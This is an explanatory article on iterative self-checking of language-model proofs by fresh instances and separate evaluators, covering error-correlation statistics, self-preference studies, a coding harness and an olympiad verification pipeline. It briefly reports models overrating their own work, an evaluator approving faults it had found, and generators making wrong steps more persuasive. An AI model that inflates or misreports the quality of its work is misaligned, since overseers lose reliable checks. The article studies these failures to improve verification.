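# Iterative self-checking by language models: proofs critiqued by fresh instances, by hand and in agent harnesses

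## How the loop works and what a passed check is worth

Iterative self-checking is a procedure for finding and fixing errors in a large language model's writing. One run of the model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) produces an answer, a separate run of the same model looks for mistakes, and the first run revises. The cycle repeats until the check finds no errors. Mathematical proofs are a natural use for it because a single wrong step invalidates a proof, and an unsolved problem has no known solution to compare against. A person can run the procedure by hand in two browser tabs, while companies and research groups run it as software. In both cases, it is hard to know how much "no errors found" is worth when it comes from the model that wrote the proof.

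An instance is a separate conversation with a model, or a separate call to it from a program. Its context is all the text available to it when it answers, including the user's messages, its own earlier replies and any pasted documents. Nothing passes from one instance to another unless somebody copies it across (some chatbots have a memory feature that carries notes between conversations, and the user should switch it off here). All instances of a model share its weights, the numbers fixed by training that determine how the model continues a text. Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2026), in *Thinking Machines*, class self-checking procedures as inference-time scaling, which means spending more computation on an answer without changing the weights. They distinguish drawing many answers and picking one from refining a single answer over several turns.

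### A session by hand

The invented session below concerns the true statement that q² − 1 is divisible by 24 for every prime number q greater than 3. For example, 5² − 1 is 24 and 7² − 1 is 48. The flaw in the session comes from a list of common invalid steps that Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) included in one of their checking prompts for *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*

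The person opens a conversation and types: "Prove or disprove: for every prime q > 3, q² − 1 is divisible by 24. Give a reason for every step, and mark any step you cannot justify." The prompt includes "or disprove" because models given a false statement usually claim to prove it, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a report on the MathArena evaluation platform. Asking only for a proof of an open conjecture, which may be false, therefore makes a wrong proof more likely.

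The reply gives this argument. The primes that divide 24 are 2 and 3. Since q is odd, q² − 1 is even. Since 3 does not divide q, q² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so 3 divides q² − 1. Every prime factor of 24 therefore divides q² − 1, so 24 does too.

The person copies only the statement and the proof into a new conversation and adds this request: "Here are a statement and a proposed proof, which may or may not be correct. Go through it line by line. Quote the first step that does not follow and explain why, with a counterexample if you can find one. Check also that the argument proves the statement as given. If every step holds, answer: no errors found." The reply identifies an error in the last step. The number 30 is divisible by 2 and by 3 but not by 24, because 24 has three factors of 2 and 30 has only one. The draft proves only divisibility by 6.

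The person now has to decide whether the objection is sound. Here, quick arithmetic shows that it is, so they paste it into the first conversation with this message: "A reviewer raised the objection below. If it is right, correct the proof and write it out again in full. If it is wrong, explain why. Do not change the statement." The revised proof uses the fact that q − 1 and q + 1 are consecutive even numbers, so one of them is a multiple of 4 and their product, q² − 1, is a multiple of 8. Since q² − 1 is also a multiple of 3, and 8 and 3 have no common factor, it is divisible by 24. The person pastes this version into a third conversation with the same checking request, without mentioning the earlier fault, because saying that the proof had been fixed would be a hint to pass it. The model replies "no errors found", and the person stops.

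The first conversation was the generator, the instance that writes and revises the proof. The other two were checkers, which research papers also call critics, verifiers or graders. Each checker was a fresh instance, meaning that it received the finished proof but not the conversation that produced it. This manual loop follows the four phases that *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) sets out for documents and code: produce the text, export it without its history, review it in a new session, and feed the findings back. Song's reviewer doesn't see the original instructions either, but a proof checker needs the problem statement to notice when a proof proves something else.

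Judging the objections is the person's hardest job, and their quality varies widely between models. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) reviewed proofs that human graders had marked correct but a model had rejected. Of 20 such rejections by GPT-5, nine identified critical errors that the graders had missed, nine identified small slips, and two were nonsense. Of 20 by Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller open model, 18 were nonsense. With some models, a person who forwards every objection unread will mostly damage good proofs.

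A harness, or scaffold, is software that calls models repeatedly, passes text between them and applies a stopping rule. In some harnesses, an instance can start and direct other instances, called subagents. A one-shot run consists of a single prompt and a single answer.

### Why a fresh instance, and what it leaves unchanged

A new conversation does not contain the author's reasoning. Song argues that the instructions, half-finished attempts and design decisions in a long session anchor the model's later judgement of the result, so it defends the text when it should examine it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) provides some direct evidence that models treat their own text differently from text supplied to them. It compared how often models corrected the same error in each, and reports an average "blind spot" of 64.5 percent (41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4). Tests of fresh sessions on whole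 documents have shown smaller and less consistent gains.

The other argument is that checking a proof should be easier than finding one. A checker only has to confirm that each line follows from the lines before it and that the last line is the statement to be proved. Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), who built a proof-writing system for olympiad problems, connect this in *Escaping the Cognitive Well* with the P ≠ NP conjecture, which holds that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. They add that the argument supports only a verdict of correct or incorrect. A checker may find a gap without being able to work out how to close it, in which case it cannot judge whether the proof is nearly done or hopeless.

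The argument also assumes a proof with every line spelled out, but proofs in ordinary prose skip steps. To check a sentence that begins "it follows easily that", the checker has to supply the missing reasoning, which is the same kind of work as finding a proof. Naik and colleagues read flawed proofs that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, had passed. They found that the checker sometimes repeated the faulty step and approved it, and other times invented the missing argument and credited the proof with it.

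Clearing the context does not change a model's weights, so the model keeps its tendency to make certain errors. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) isolated this effect in six small open models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers in a fresh context without being told which model had written them, so a shared conversation could not have influenced its judgment. All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of the other models. The odds were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher after adjustment for lenient judges and for errors that fool every model. When the models answered the question again without seeing their first answer, they made the same or a compatible error in 79 percent of cases. These rates may not carry over to proofs, because the models were small and worked with images, and because a proof shows more of its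 reasoning than a one-line diagnosis does.

There is less evidence for proofs, but it points the same way. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a grader built on OpenAI's o3 that erred on 28.9 percent of o3's own proofs, compared with 23.3 and 16.9 percent for the other generators it names, though o3's proofs may simply be harder to grade. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems with checkable answers. A model gained least from checking its own solutions and most from having a model of another family check them, and the gain shrank as the two models' solutions became more alike. These results support cross-model review, in which the checker is a different model, usually from another developer.

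A false acceptance occurs when a checker passes a wrong proof. Correlated errors are mistakes that a generator and a checker, or two checkers, have in common, so the second fails where the first did.

### The chance that a passed proof is right

Let p be the chance that a proof is right before anyone checks it, t the share of right proofs that the checker passes, and f the share of wrong proofs that it passes. Then the chance that a passed proof is right is

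pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of proofs are right (p = 0.2), and that the checker passes 90% of right proofs (t = 0.9) and 20% of wrong ones (f = 0.2). Out of 1,000 proofs, 180 of the 200 right ones pass, and so do 160 of the 800 wrong ones. So 180 of the 340 passed proofs are right, or about 53%. Although the checker judges most proofs of either kind correctly, a proof that passes is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, because most of the proofs were wrong before checking.

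If a second check is independent of the first, it passes 162 of the remaining 180 right proofs and 32 of the remaining 160 wrong ones, which raises the share of passed proofs that are right to about 0.84. If it is fully correlated with the first, it passes the same proofs again and the share stays at 0.53. The user sees two passes in both cases and can't tell from them whether the checks were independent.

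Real checks lie somewhere between, and they can be correlated even though a model chooses its words partly at random. Suppose that 600 of the 800 wrong proofs contain a flaw the checker always catches, while 200 contain a subtle one that it misses four times in five. The overall f is still 0.2, and the first check still passes 160 wrong proofs. But all 160 have the subtle flaw, so a second check passes 128 of them. Of the 290 proofs that pass both checks, 162 are correct, so a proof with two clean verdicts has a probability of about 0.56 of being correct.

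*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this loss for nine models from seven families, which judged, among other things, whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli uses a standard formula from survey statistics, in which k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent ones. With φ at 0.391, the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with the 99.99 percent expected if their errors were independent. The correct label in these tests was the majority opinion of 100 people, so a few of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But nine fresh instances of a single model would probably disagree less than these models, which came from different companies.

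The illustrative values of t and f are fairly close to measured ones. In tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-5-mini examined olympiad proofs first whole and then in ever smaller pieces, and passed 85.0 percent of the right proofs and 18.4 percent of the wrong ones. Dang and colleagues report that their deliberately strict grader gave high marks to 17.2 percent of bad proofs and withheld them from 26.1 percent of good ones. Nobody knows p for an open problem. If p is 0.02 instead of 0.2, the probability that the proof is right is 0.08 after one pass and 0.29 after two fully independent passes.

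### Retries and approval rules

So far each proof has faced a fixed number of checks. The loop does something else: a rejection leads to another round, and an acceptance ends the session. Suppose a wrong proof stays wrong through ten rounds, because the revisions only change its wording, and each round brings one independent check with f = 0.2. The chance that all ten checks reject it is 0.8¹⁰, about 0.11, so it gets through with probability 0.89. Right proofs given ten chances nearly always pass too. Put those two pass rates into the formula and a proof that passed at some point within ten rounds is right with probability 0.22, barely above the 0.2 it started with. (All these figures are again illustrative.)

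The calculation understates the value of revision, since an objection sometimes leads to a real repair, as it did with the factor of 24. Let r be the chance that a revision turns a wrong proof into a right one, and assume that revision never spoils a right proof and that the rounds continue until something passes. A wrong first draft then ends as an accepted wrong proof with probability f / (f + (1 − f)r). With r = 0.1, that probability is 0.71, and 43 percent of all sessions end with a right proof. With r = 0.5, 73 percent of sessions do.

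The alternative is to discard a rejected proof and have a new instance write another without seeing the old one. Each new draft again has probability p of being correct, so the accepted proof is right with probability 0.53 however many drafts it took. On these numbers, revising beats discarding only if a revision succeeds more than 17.5 percent of the time. This threshold assumes that f stays constant, but revising against a checker's objections can converge on a wrong proof that the checker passes. To reduce that risk, Dang and colleagues have one generator in each later round start from scratch.

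Accuracy also has a ceiling when failed answers are discarded. Lu and colleagues point out that if answers are drawn until one passes, accuracy approaches the checker's precision, which is what the formula above gives. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) had made the same point about computer programs checked by tests, where no amount of computing raises accuracy past the limit set by false acceptances. It also noted that problems which need many attempts tend to be the hard ones, where a pass is more likely to be false. This matters especially for open problems, because a model may be unable to prove the statement at all. In that case p is zero, and with f = 0.2 a false proof still passes after five drafts on average. A long run of failures before a pass should therefore lower one's confidence in it. The ceiling disappears only when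 f is effectively zero, as with a compiler for Lean, a programming language in which a proof is accepted only if every step follows by its logical rules.

Short of that, the remedy is to ask for more than one pass on the same text. Under a k-of-n rule, n checkers examine one version and it goes through if at least k approve. If each approves with probability a, independently, the version passes with probability equal to the sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) aⁱ (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i checkers out of n. Setting a to 0.9 for right proofs and 0.2 for wrong ones, with p = 0.2, gives these illustrative values:

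| Approvals required | Right proofs that pass | Wrong proofs that pass | Chance that a passed proof is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| 1 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| 4 of 6 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

Stopping at the first pass is the 1-of-10 rule in disguise. With fully correlated checks every row falls back to 0.53.

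Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, tested a 4-of-6 rule, discarding each rejected output and drawing a new one. They chose a mathematics question on which GPT-4o-mini gave in to a user pressing a wrong answer, or otherwise went wrong, 62 percent of the time. Among 1,000 approved answers, the failure rate was 15.6 percent, close to the 15.5 percent predicted by the independent formula. In a second test, with a chatbot guarding a password, the formula predicted 2.2 percent and the actual rate was 3.2 percent. The formula tends to underestimate failures because some bad outputs are more convincing than others, and the convincing ones are more likely to be approved. Watts and Sokol prove that stricter rules can make the failure rate arbitrarily low, provided that some good output wins approval more often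 than every bad one. This guarantee doesn't cover problems the model cannot solve, because it has no good output to approve.

For proofs, majority rules look weaker than the table suggests. Huang and colleagues found that majority voting hardly changed a checker's performance on olympiad proofs, while rejecting a proof as soon as any check found a flaw improved it steadily. The subtle flaws from the earlier example explain why. If each check overlooks a flaw four times in five, a 2-of-3 rule passes the flawed proof with probability 0.90, compared with 0.80 for a single check, whereas requiring all three checks to pass lowers it to 0.51.

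Requiring every check to approve a proof means that some correct proofs are rejected, and the benefit also depends on the checks differing. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, accept a proof only if every run accepts it. They tested GPT-5.5 on 16 research-level proofs in which referees had found 24 errors. Reading the whole proof once caught 54 percent of the errors, and further readings added almost nothing. When the model first rewrote each proof as separate modules, with stated premises and conclusions, and checked each module alone, one run caught 66 percent and repeated runs caught 71 percent. Naik and colleagues varied the instructions instead. They accept a proof if at least 8 of 12 calls approve it. Five calls use a general grading prompt and seven use specialised ones, such as checking that each theorem's conditions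 hold or comparing what the proof shows with what the problem asked. This did better than using the best single prompt twelve times, which produced votes that were too highly correlated.

Any such rule has to be applied separately to each version of the proof, counting every verdict on that version. A person who collects three approvals from scattered rounds and leaves out the rejections in between is not applying a 3-of-3 rule. Even a strict rule becomes less reliable when it is applied repeatedly. If a wrong proof faces ten complete 3-of-3 panels, each independent and with f = 0.2, it passes at least one with probability 0.08. That is far below 0.89 but about ten times the risk of a single panel. The stopping rule should therefore limit the number of rounds as well as specify k and n, and the person should set all three before the first check.

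## Does a separate reviewer find more errors?

Checking a proof in a new conversation is worthwhile only if it lets through fewer wrong proofs than checking in the original conversation would, without rejecting many more correct ones. Most of the evidence comes from exam questions, code and documents, where the experimenters know the right answer or planted the errors. The earliest studies had no separate reviewer.

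### Models that criticise themselves

In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a model wrote an answer, commented on it and rewrote it, for up to four rounds. Across seven tasks, the rewritten answers scored about 20 percentage points higher on average than the first ones. Gains were largest where quality was a matter of preference: the score of GPT-4's dialogue replies rose from 25.4 to 74.6 percent. On school-level maths problems, GPT-4 rose only from 92.9 to 93.1 percent and GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1. The criticism was the weak step, since ChatGPT's feedback on maths answers was "everything looks good" in 94 percent of cases, although about a quarter of its first answers were wrong. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain on maths rose above 5 points. According to the paper's formulas, the feedback call received only the problem, the draft and some worked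 examples of feedback, so a nearly fresh context was not enough to make the model critical.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer, review the answer and answer again, with no outside information. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, fell from 95.5 percent to 91.5 after one round and 89.0 after two. GPT-4 was tested on only 200 of the problems, so its total drop was 13 questions, but Llama-2 fell from 62.0 to 36.5 percent on a sample of the same size. GPT-3.5 was tested on all 1,319 problems and usually kept its first answer. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right one with a wrong one than the reverse. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy still dropped from 91.5 to 88.0 percent in the first round when it was told, in neutral wording, that its answer "could be either correct or incorrect".

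The same paper explains why earlier studies had found gains. Some had used the answer key to decide when to stop, which kept right answers from being revised. GPT-3.5 improved from 75.9 to 84.3 percent on GSM8K this way, but an open problem has no answer key. Other gains came from a vague first prompt. One Self-Refine task required a text containing 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt did not clearly ask for all of them, and the criticism then pointed out the missing ones. When Huang and his co-authors put the requirement in the first prompt, a single answer covered 81.8 percent of the concepts, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1. They also compared debate with majority voting, using nine responses for each. Three instances debating over two rounds reached 83.0 percent on GSM8K, while a majority vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2.

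These models date from 2023, and later work shows that the result depends on training. *Self-Correction Bench* found the large blind spot in 14 models without reasoning training, using errors that the experimenter had inserted. Reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering, had a small blind spot or none. The paper traces the difference to training data, since reasoning data contain many examples of a writer noticing and correcting a mistake and ordinary instruction data contain almost none. Adding the word "Wait" after the faulty answer reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent. Presenting a text as somebody else's also helped much less when the models had made the errors themselves. When the same text came from the user, they caught between 4.3 and 10.8 percent of the errors they had left uncorrected.

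Newer models can still misjudge their own work when they review it in the same conversation where they wrote it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for real software bugs and rate how likely each patch was to be correct, then checked the patches with the project's tests. In a new context, the ratings placed a working patch above a failing one about 99 percent of the time. This fell to 92 percent when the model gave its rating in the next turn of the same conversation, and to 89 percent when it gave the rating in the same reply as the patch. Sharing a conversation raised the ratings mostly for patches that failed. Telling the model in a new context that it had written the patch made little difference, so the bias comes more from the structure of the conversation than from any claim about authorship. The 99 percent baseline also means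 that these patches were easy to judge, so the test reveals little about errors that a fresh instance would also miss.

Stated authorship seems to matter more when the criticism is returned to the model that wrote the answer. *Who Flips?* (2026) gave seven models an argument against their own answer, sometimes anonymously and sometimes labelled as the model's own earlier reasoning. All seven changed their answers more often with the label, by 7.1 percentage points on average. A person returning an objection to the generator should therefore not mention that the same model wrote it, since the label makes the objection more persuasive without making it more correct.

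### Thirty texts with planted errors

Song's *Cross-Context Review* directly tests review in a fresh session. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 texts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each text then received five planted errors, 150 in all. For example, a function for counting business days treated Saturday as a working day, and a script credited a technical standard to the wrong company. The same model reviewed every text three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 reviews.

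Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the reviewer's findings that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if both are high. A reviewer who lists four problems in a text, one of them a planted error, has a precision of 1/4, a recall of 1/5 and an F1 of about 22 percent. The averages were:

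| Reviewer | What it saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | The conversation that produced the text | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Subagent | The text and the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The first version of the paper claimed that the fresh session beat all three alternatives. That claim depended on the first of the three runs, in which the fresh session scored 37.2 percent and a single same-session review scored 25.7. In the other two runs, the fresh session scored 25.0 and 23.7 and did not come first. While reusing the data, Song found that 92 percent of the findings in one same-session run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Those findings may not have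 been the model's output, so the revised version excludes that run. Without it, the fresh session's lead over a single same-session review shrinks to 1.5 points, which is not significant (p = 0.26), and neither is its lead over the subagent (p = 0.057). Its lead over a second review in the same session remains significant (p = 0.004).

So the experiment supports only the narrow advice that a second review should be done in a new session. Even this comparison is flawed, because the fresh-session reviews were mostly in English and the same-session reviews in Korean, while the program that matched findings to planted errors used Korean descriptions of those errors. The program also counted correct objections to unplanted faults as false alarms, which lowers precision in every row. And since every text contained five errors, the experiment could not measure how often a reviewer passes a flawless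 text or a flawed one, the two rates that determine how informative a pass is.

The low recall is harder to dismiss. Fresh sessions found 40 percent of the errors Song classed as critical and 27 percent of all errors. Separate sessions also missed errors in the paper itself. One reviewed the draft and reported 15 errors, and a later one found wrong or invented author names in 7 of the paper's 15 references. The first published version still wrongly stated that the ranking of the four conditions held in all three runs, and it attributed figures to another paper that does not contain them.

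### Adding a different model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) later extended the experiment to ten conditions and 900 sessions. It reused the 360 earlier reviews and added 540 by three models from other developers (OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Each new model did some reviews with the original request and some without it.

As a single reviewer, a different model was not clearly better than a fresh session of Claude. GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 32.3 percent and Claude 28.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest of the three, had 24.0. GPT-5.4 scored almost the same without seeing the request (32.1 percent). This is mildly reassuring for proofs, where the checker has to see the problem statement.

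The reviewers differed in which errors they found. In the first run, Claude matched 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 matched 64, but only 35 were the same. Together they matched 85, or 56.7 percent. Two fresh Claude sessions together matched 64, or 42.7 percent, so the second session added only eight errors. The gap between the two pairs is statistically significant (p = 0.006 after correction for multiple comparisons). The gap was smaller in most other pairings of runs, but even the worst Claude and GPT-5.4 pair, at 44.7 percent, matched more errors than the best pair of Claude sessions.

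Changing the session had much less effect on which errors the reviewer found. Song measured overlap as the number of errors found by both reviewers divided by the number found by either. Two fresh Claude sessions overlapped by 52.2 percent on average, and a fresh session overlapped with a same-session review by 59.9 percent. Claude overlapped with GPT-5.4 by 46.1 percent and with Gemini 2.5 Flash by 36.5 percent. This suggests that starting a new conversation does little to change which errors the model misses, although overlap also falls when one reviewer finds fewer errors.

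Reviewer ability may explain the mixed pair's success just as well as independence. On the 29 texts where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair matched 82, which is not a significant difference. Most of the improvement over two Claude sessions might therefore come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer of these texts. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third model raised the total only from 56.7 to 58.0 percent. Song also applied the comparison to an older public set of model answers with known errors, where the mixed pair found only 0.5 points more than two same-model reviews, a difference that could also be due to chance.

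Different models also raise different false alarms. By a rough keyword count, 9.4 percent of the outside reviewers' false alarms came from gaps in their own knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer said that a real tool or feature from the generator's developer did not exist. The outside models did best on tutorials, where all six of their conditions beat all four Claude conditions. The fresh Claude session had the highest F1 on code.

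Song wrote both papers alone, and the comparisons depend on Claude reviews whose raw output does not survive. Song describes those records as unverified, and nobody checked the matching program's decisions by hand. Errors planted in code and tutorials also differ from the flaws in a model's proof. An experimenter plants an error in otherwise sound text, whereas a model usually writes a false step because it evaluates the step as correct. A second instance of the model is then more likely to accept the step, so a fresh session may do worse on proofs than on Song's texts.

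### Errors that models share

Larger studies of exam questions show that different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models' answers to questions that both got wrong. On one leaderboard, according to Song's summary, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, whereas picking at random among three wrong options would have produced agreement a third of the time. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. Models from separate developers did not always err independently. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described any connection.

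The pattern also holds for models that act as judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models decide which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a smaller open one was only 0.07. Under the formula that Kohli borrowed from survey statistics, two judges with a correlation of 0.42 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and two with a correlation of 0.07 to about 1.9. But the open models were less accurate, and someone choosing a second checker often has to trade ability against independence. Song's results for Gemini 2.5 Flash suggest that a weak reviewer is a poor choice even if it is highly independent.

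Average correlations can also understate how often every model fails the same question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models all failed the same 16 of 480 questions, or 3.3 percent. A standard statistical model based on their pairwise correlations predicted 0.11 percent. On a harder set, they all failed the same 6 of 200 questions, or 3 percent, compared with a predicted 0.5 percent. The counts are small, but the gap remained when the pool included only one model per developer.

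Voting does not solve the problem of shared errors, because the models that make the same error outvote the one that avoids it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent. In an exam, nothing distinguishes a correct minority answer from a wrong one. This is less of a problem in proof checking, because each objection is about a particular step, and a person can examine that step regardless of how many checkers objected to it.

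### Preference for their own text

Several studies report that models acting as judges prefer their own answers. A judge's own answer may be the better one, so careful studies count only the cases where it was worse than the alternative. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this is not enough, because a model that got a question wrong may be unable to recognise a right answer to it, and may then pick a wrong one whoever wrote it. As a control, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asked the judge to choose again.

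They repeated four earlier studies with this control, using 16 models. On average, it accounted for 89.6 percent of the self-preference that the original methods measured, and half of the results lost statistical significance. The remaining self-preference varied by model. In a reading test, Qwen2.5-7B chose its own worse answer 30 percent of the time, but it chose other models' equally bad answers slightly more often. Gemma-2-9B still favoured its own bad answers by 22.9 points on general requests.

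For someone checking proofs, this explanation is less encouraging than a model's bias towards its own work would be. Hiding the author's name or opening a new conversation might cure that bias, but neither helps a model that cannot tell right from wrong on problems it cannot solve, which include most open problems. A different model of similar ability would have the same difficulty.

More recent tests still find some self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than a panel of other models did. Hiding which model wrote each answer made little difference; the bias was about eight percent smaller when the names were visible. Judges were about as generous to other answers from their own model family. Related models may find the same claims plausible, which would explain this pattern without any model recognising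 its own writing.

More precise grading questions may reduce the effect, though the evidence is mixed. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) had judges mark medical answers against lists of separate criteria. Bias was comparatively low on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify, but Gemma judges overrated a small Gemma model by up to 11 points. In the other medical study, removing the list of criteria had little effect on the preference. Asking a checker to quote the first invalid step and give a counterexample is therefore sensible, but will not make the checker neutral.

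### A separate evaluator in a coding harness

Companies that build software with models have reached the same design by trial and error. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes a harness built at Anthropic that turns a request of one to four sentences into a working application. A planner expands the request into a detailed specification, a generator writes the program, and an evaluator tests it and sends back a list of faults. All three are instances of Anthropic's model Claude, and they communicate through files.

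Rajasekaran separated the evaluator from the generator because agents that graded their own work praised it confidently even when it was plainly mediocre. The separate evaluator also tended to be lenient towards model-written work, but making it sceptical was far easier than making a generator critical of itself, though it still took several rounds of tuning. In early runs the evaluator found real faults, then reasoned that they were unimportant and approved the work. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for verdicts that a person would have disputed, and rewrote its instructions accordingly.

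In the first version, the generator built one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator agreed on what would count as finished; the list for a game's level editor had 27 criteria. The evaluator then operated the running program through a browser and failed the sprint if any score fell below a fixed threshold. When asked to build a tool for making video games, this harness cost over 20 times as much as a single agent with the same model, Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent's game did not respond to the controls, while the harness's game could be played, with some faults. This is one comparison, judged by the person who built the harness. The harness also worked from a much more ambitious specification, written by its planner, so the improvement cannot be attributed entirely to the evaluator.

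As models improved, Anthropic removed parts of the harness. An earlier version regularly cleared the context and started a new agent from a written handover, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early when it seemed to be running out of context. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so Anthropic dropped the resets. With Opus 4.6, it also removed the sprints and ran the evaluator at the end of the build instead of after every sprint. It kept the planner because the generator built less without it. A run of this simpler harness took about four hours and $124 to produce a music editor. The evaluator still caught important omissions, including a record button that switched on and off without recording anything.

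Rajasekaran concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost only when the task is beyond what the model does reliably alone. Open conjectures easily meet that condition, but the coding evaluator also had outside feedback, which Huang and his co-authors found missing from self-correction. It could press the record button and see that nothing happened. A checker with only a written proof has to judge each step by reasoning, using the same abilities that produced the proof.

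## An Olympiad pipeline and the wrong proofs it accepted

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students with six problems, each worth seven points for a complete proof. In July 2025, Huang and Yang published a harness that applied the generate, check and revise loop to that year's problems, with no feedback except the model's own. They report in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) that it solved five of the six. When other researchers ran the same harness on harder olympiad problems, most of the proofs it accepted were wrong.

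### From first draft to verdict

The procedure has six steps, starting with a draft. The generator's instructions put rigour ahead of reaching an answer. If the model cannot find a full solution, it should present only partial results it can prove. Huang and Yang sampled these drafts and found their quality "pretty low". They attribute this to the limit on reasoning in a single call, which for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 32,768 tokens (word fragments). The model almost always used all of them on the draft, and a typical IMO problem needs more.

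In the second step, the model reviews and improves its own draft. Earlier tests of self-correction had found little benefit on maths problems, but here the step also gives the model another full reasoning budget. Huang and Yang found that the proofs consistently improved after this step.

In the third step, a fresh instance checks the solution. Its prompt contains only its instructions, the problem and the solution. The checker must report faults without correcting them or filling gaps, and it sorts them into two kinds. A critical error breaks the chain of logic, as when a proof infers A − C > B − D from A > B and C > D. The checker then skips everything that depends on the error but still examines independent parts, such as the other cases of a proof by cases. A justification gap is a step that may be true but lacks a sufficient argument, such as swapping a limit and an integral without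 giving a reason. The checker treats such a step as true and continues. Its bug report contains a verdict, a list of faults with quotations, and a log covering every step of the proof.

An optional fourth step reviews the bug report and deletes mistaken objections, which was the person's job in the manual loop. In the fifth step, the generator revises the proof and the checker examines it again. If the generator disagrees with an objection, its instructions encourage it to rewrite the passage so that the checker will not misunderstand it. Huang and Yang compare this to an author answering a mistaken referee. But if the objection is correct, the generator may make a false step more persuasive without correcting it.

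In the last step, the harness accepts a proof only after five passes in a row. Any failure sends the proof back for correction and resets the count. The harness abandons a run after ten consecutive failures or 30 rounds. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes these two limits, which come from the published code. With a check and a correction in each round, one run can make about 60 calls.

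Since most runs on a hard problem fail, the user launches several independent ones. Huang and Yang write only that they ran the procedure "some number of times" for each IMO problem. The guide to their code, *IMO 2025 Problem Solver* (Yang and Huang, 2025), gives 10 parallel runs as the default and recommends 10 to 20 for harder problems.

### Results at two competitions

The pipeline solved Problems 1 to 5 whether it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok-4 or OpenAI's GPT-5. Huang and Yang report an accuracy of 85.7 percent, or 36 of 42 points. They compare this with MathArena's tests, in which each model wrote 32 solutions to every problem and chose its best one for human grading. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6 percent in those tests, Grok-4 21.4 percent and GPT-5 38.1 percent. The comparison does not control for computation, since a single run of the pipeline can make more than 32 calls.

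In the first experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro received hints to use induction on Problem 1 and coordinates on Problem 2. It later solved both without hints, but with more computation. None of the three models solved Problem 6, which is about covering a grid with rectangular tiles while leaving one square uncovered in each row. Gemini's attempt included the false claim that every tile lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the uncovered squares. A tile can be left of the uncovered square in one row and right of it in another.

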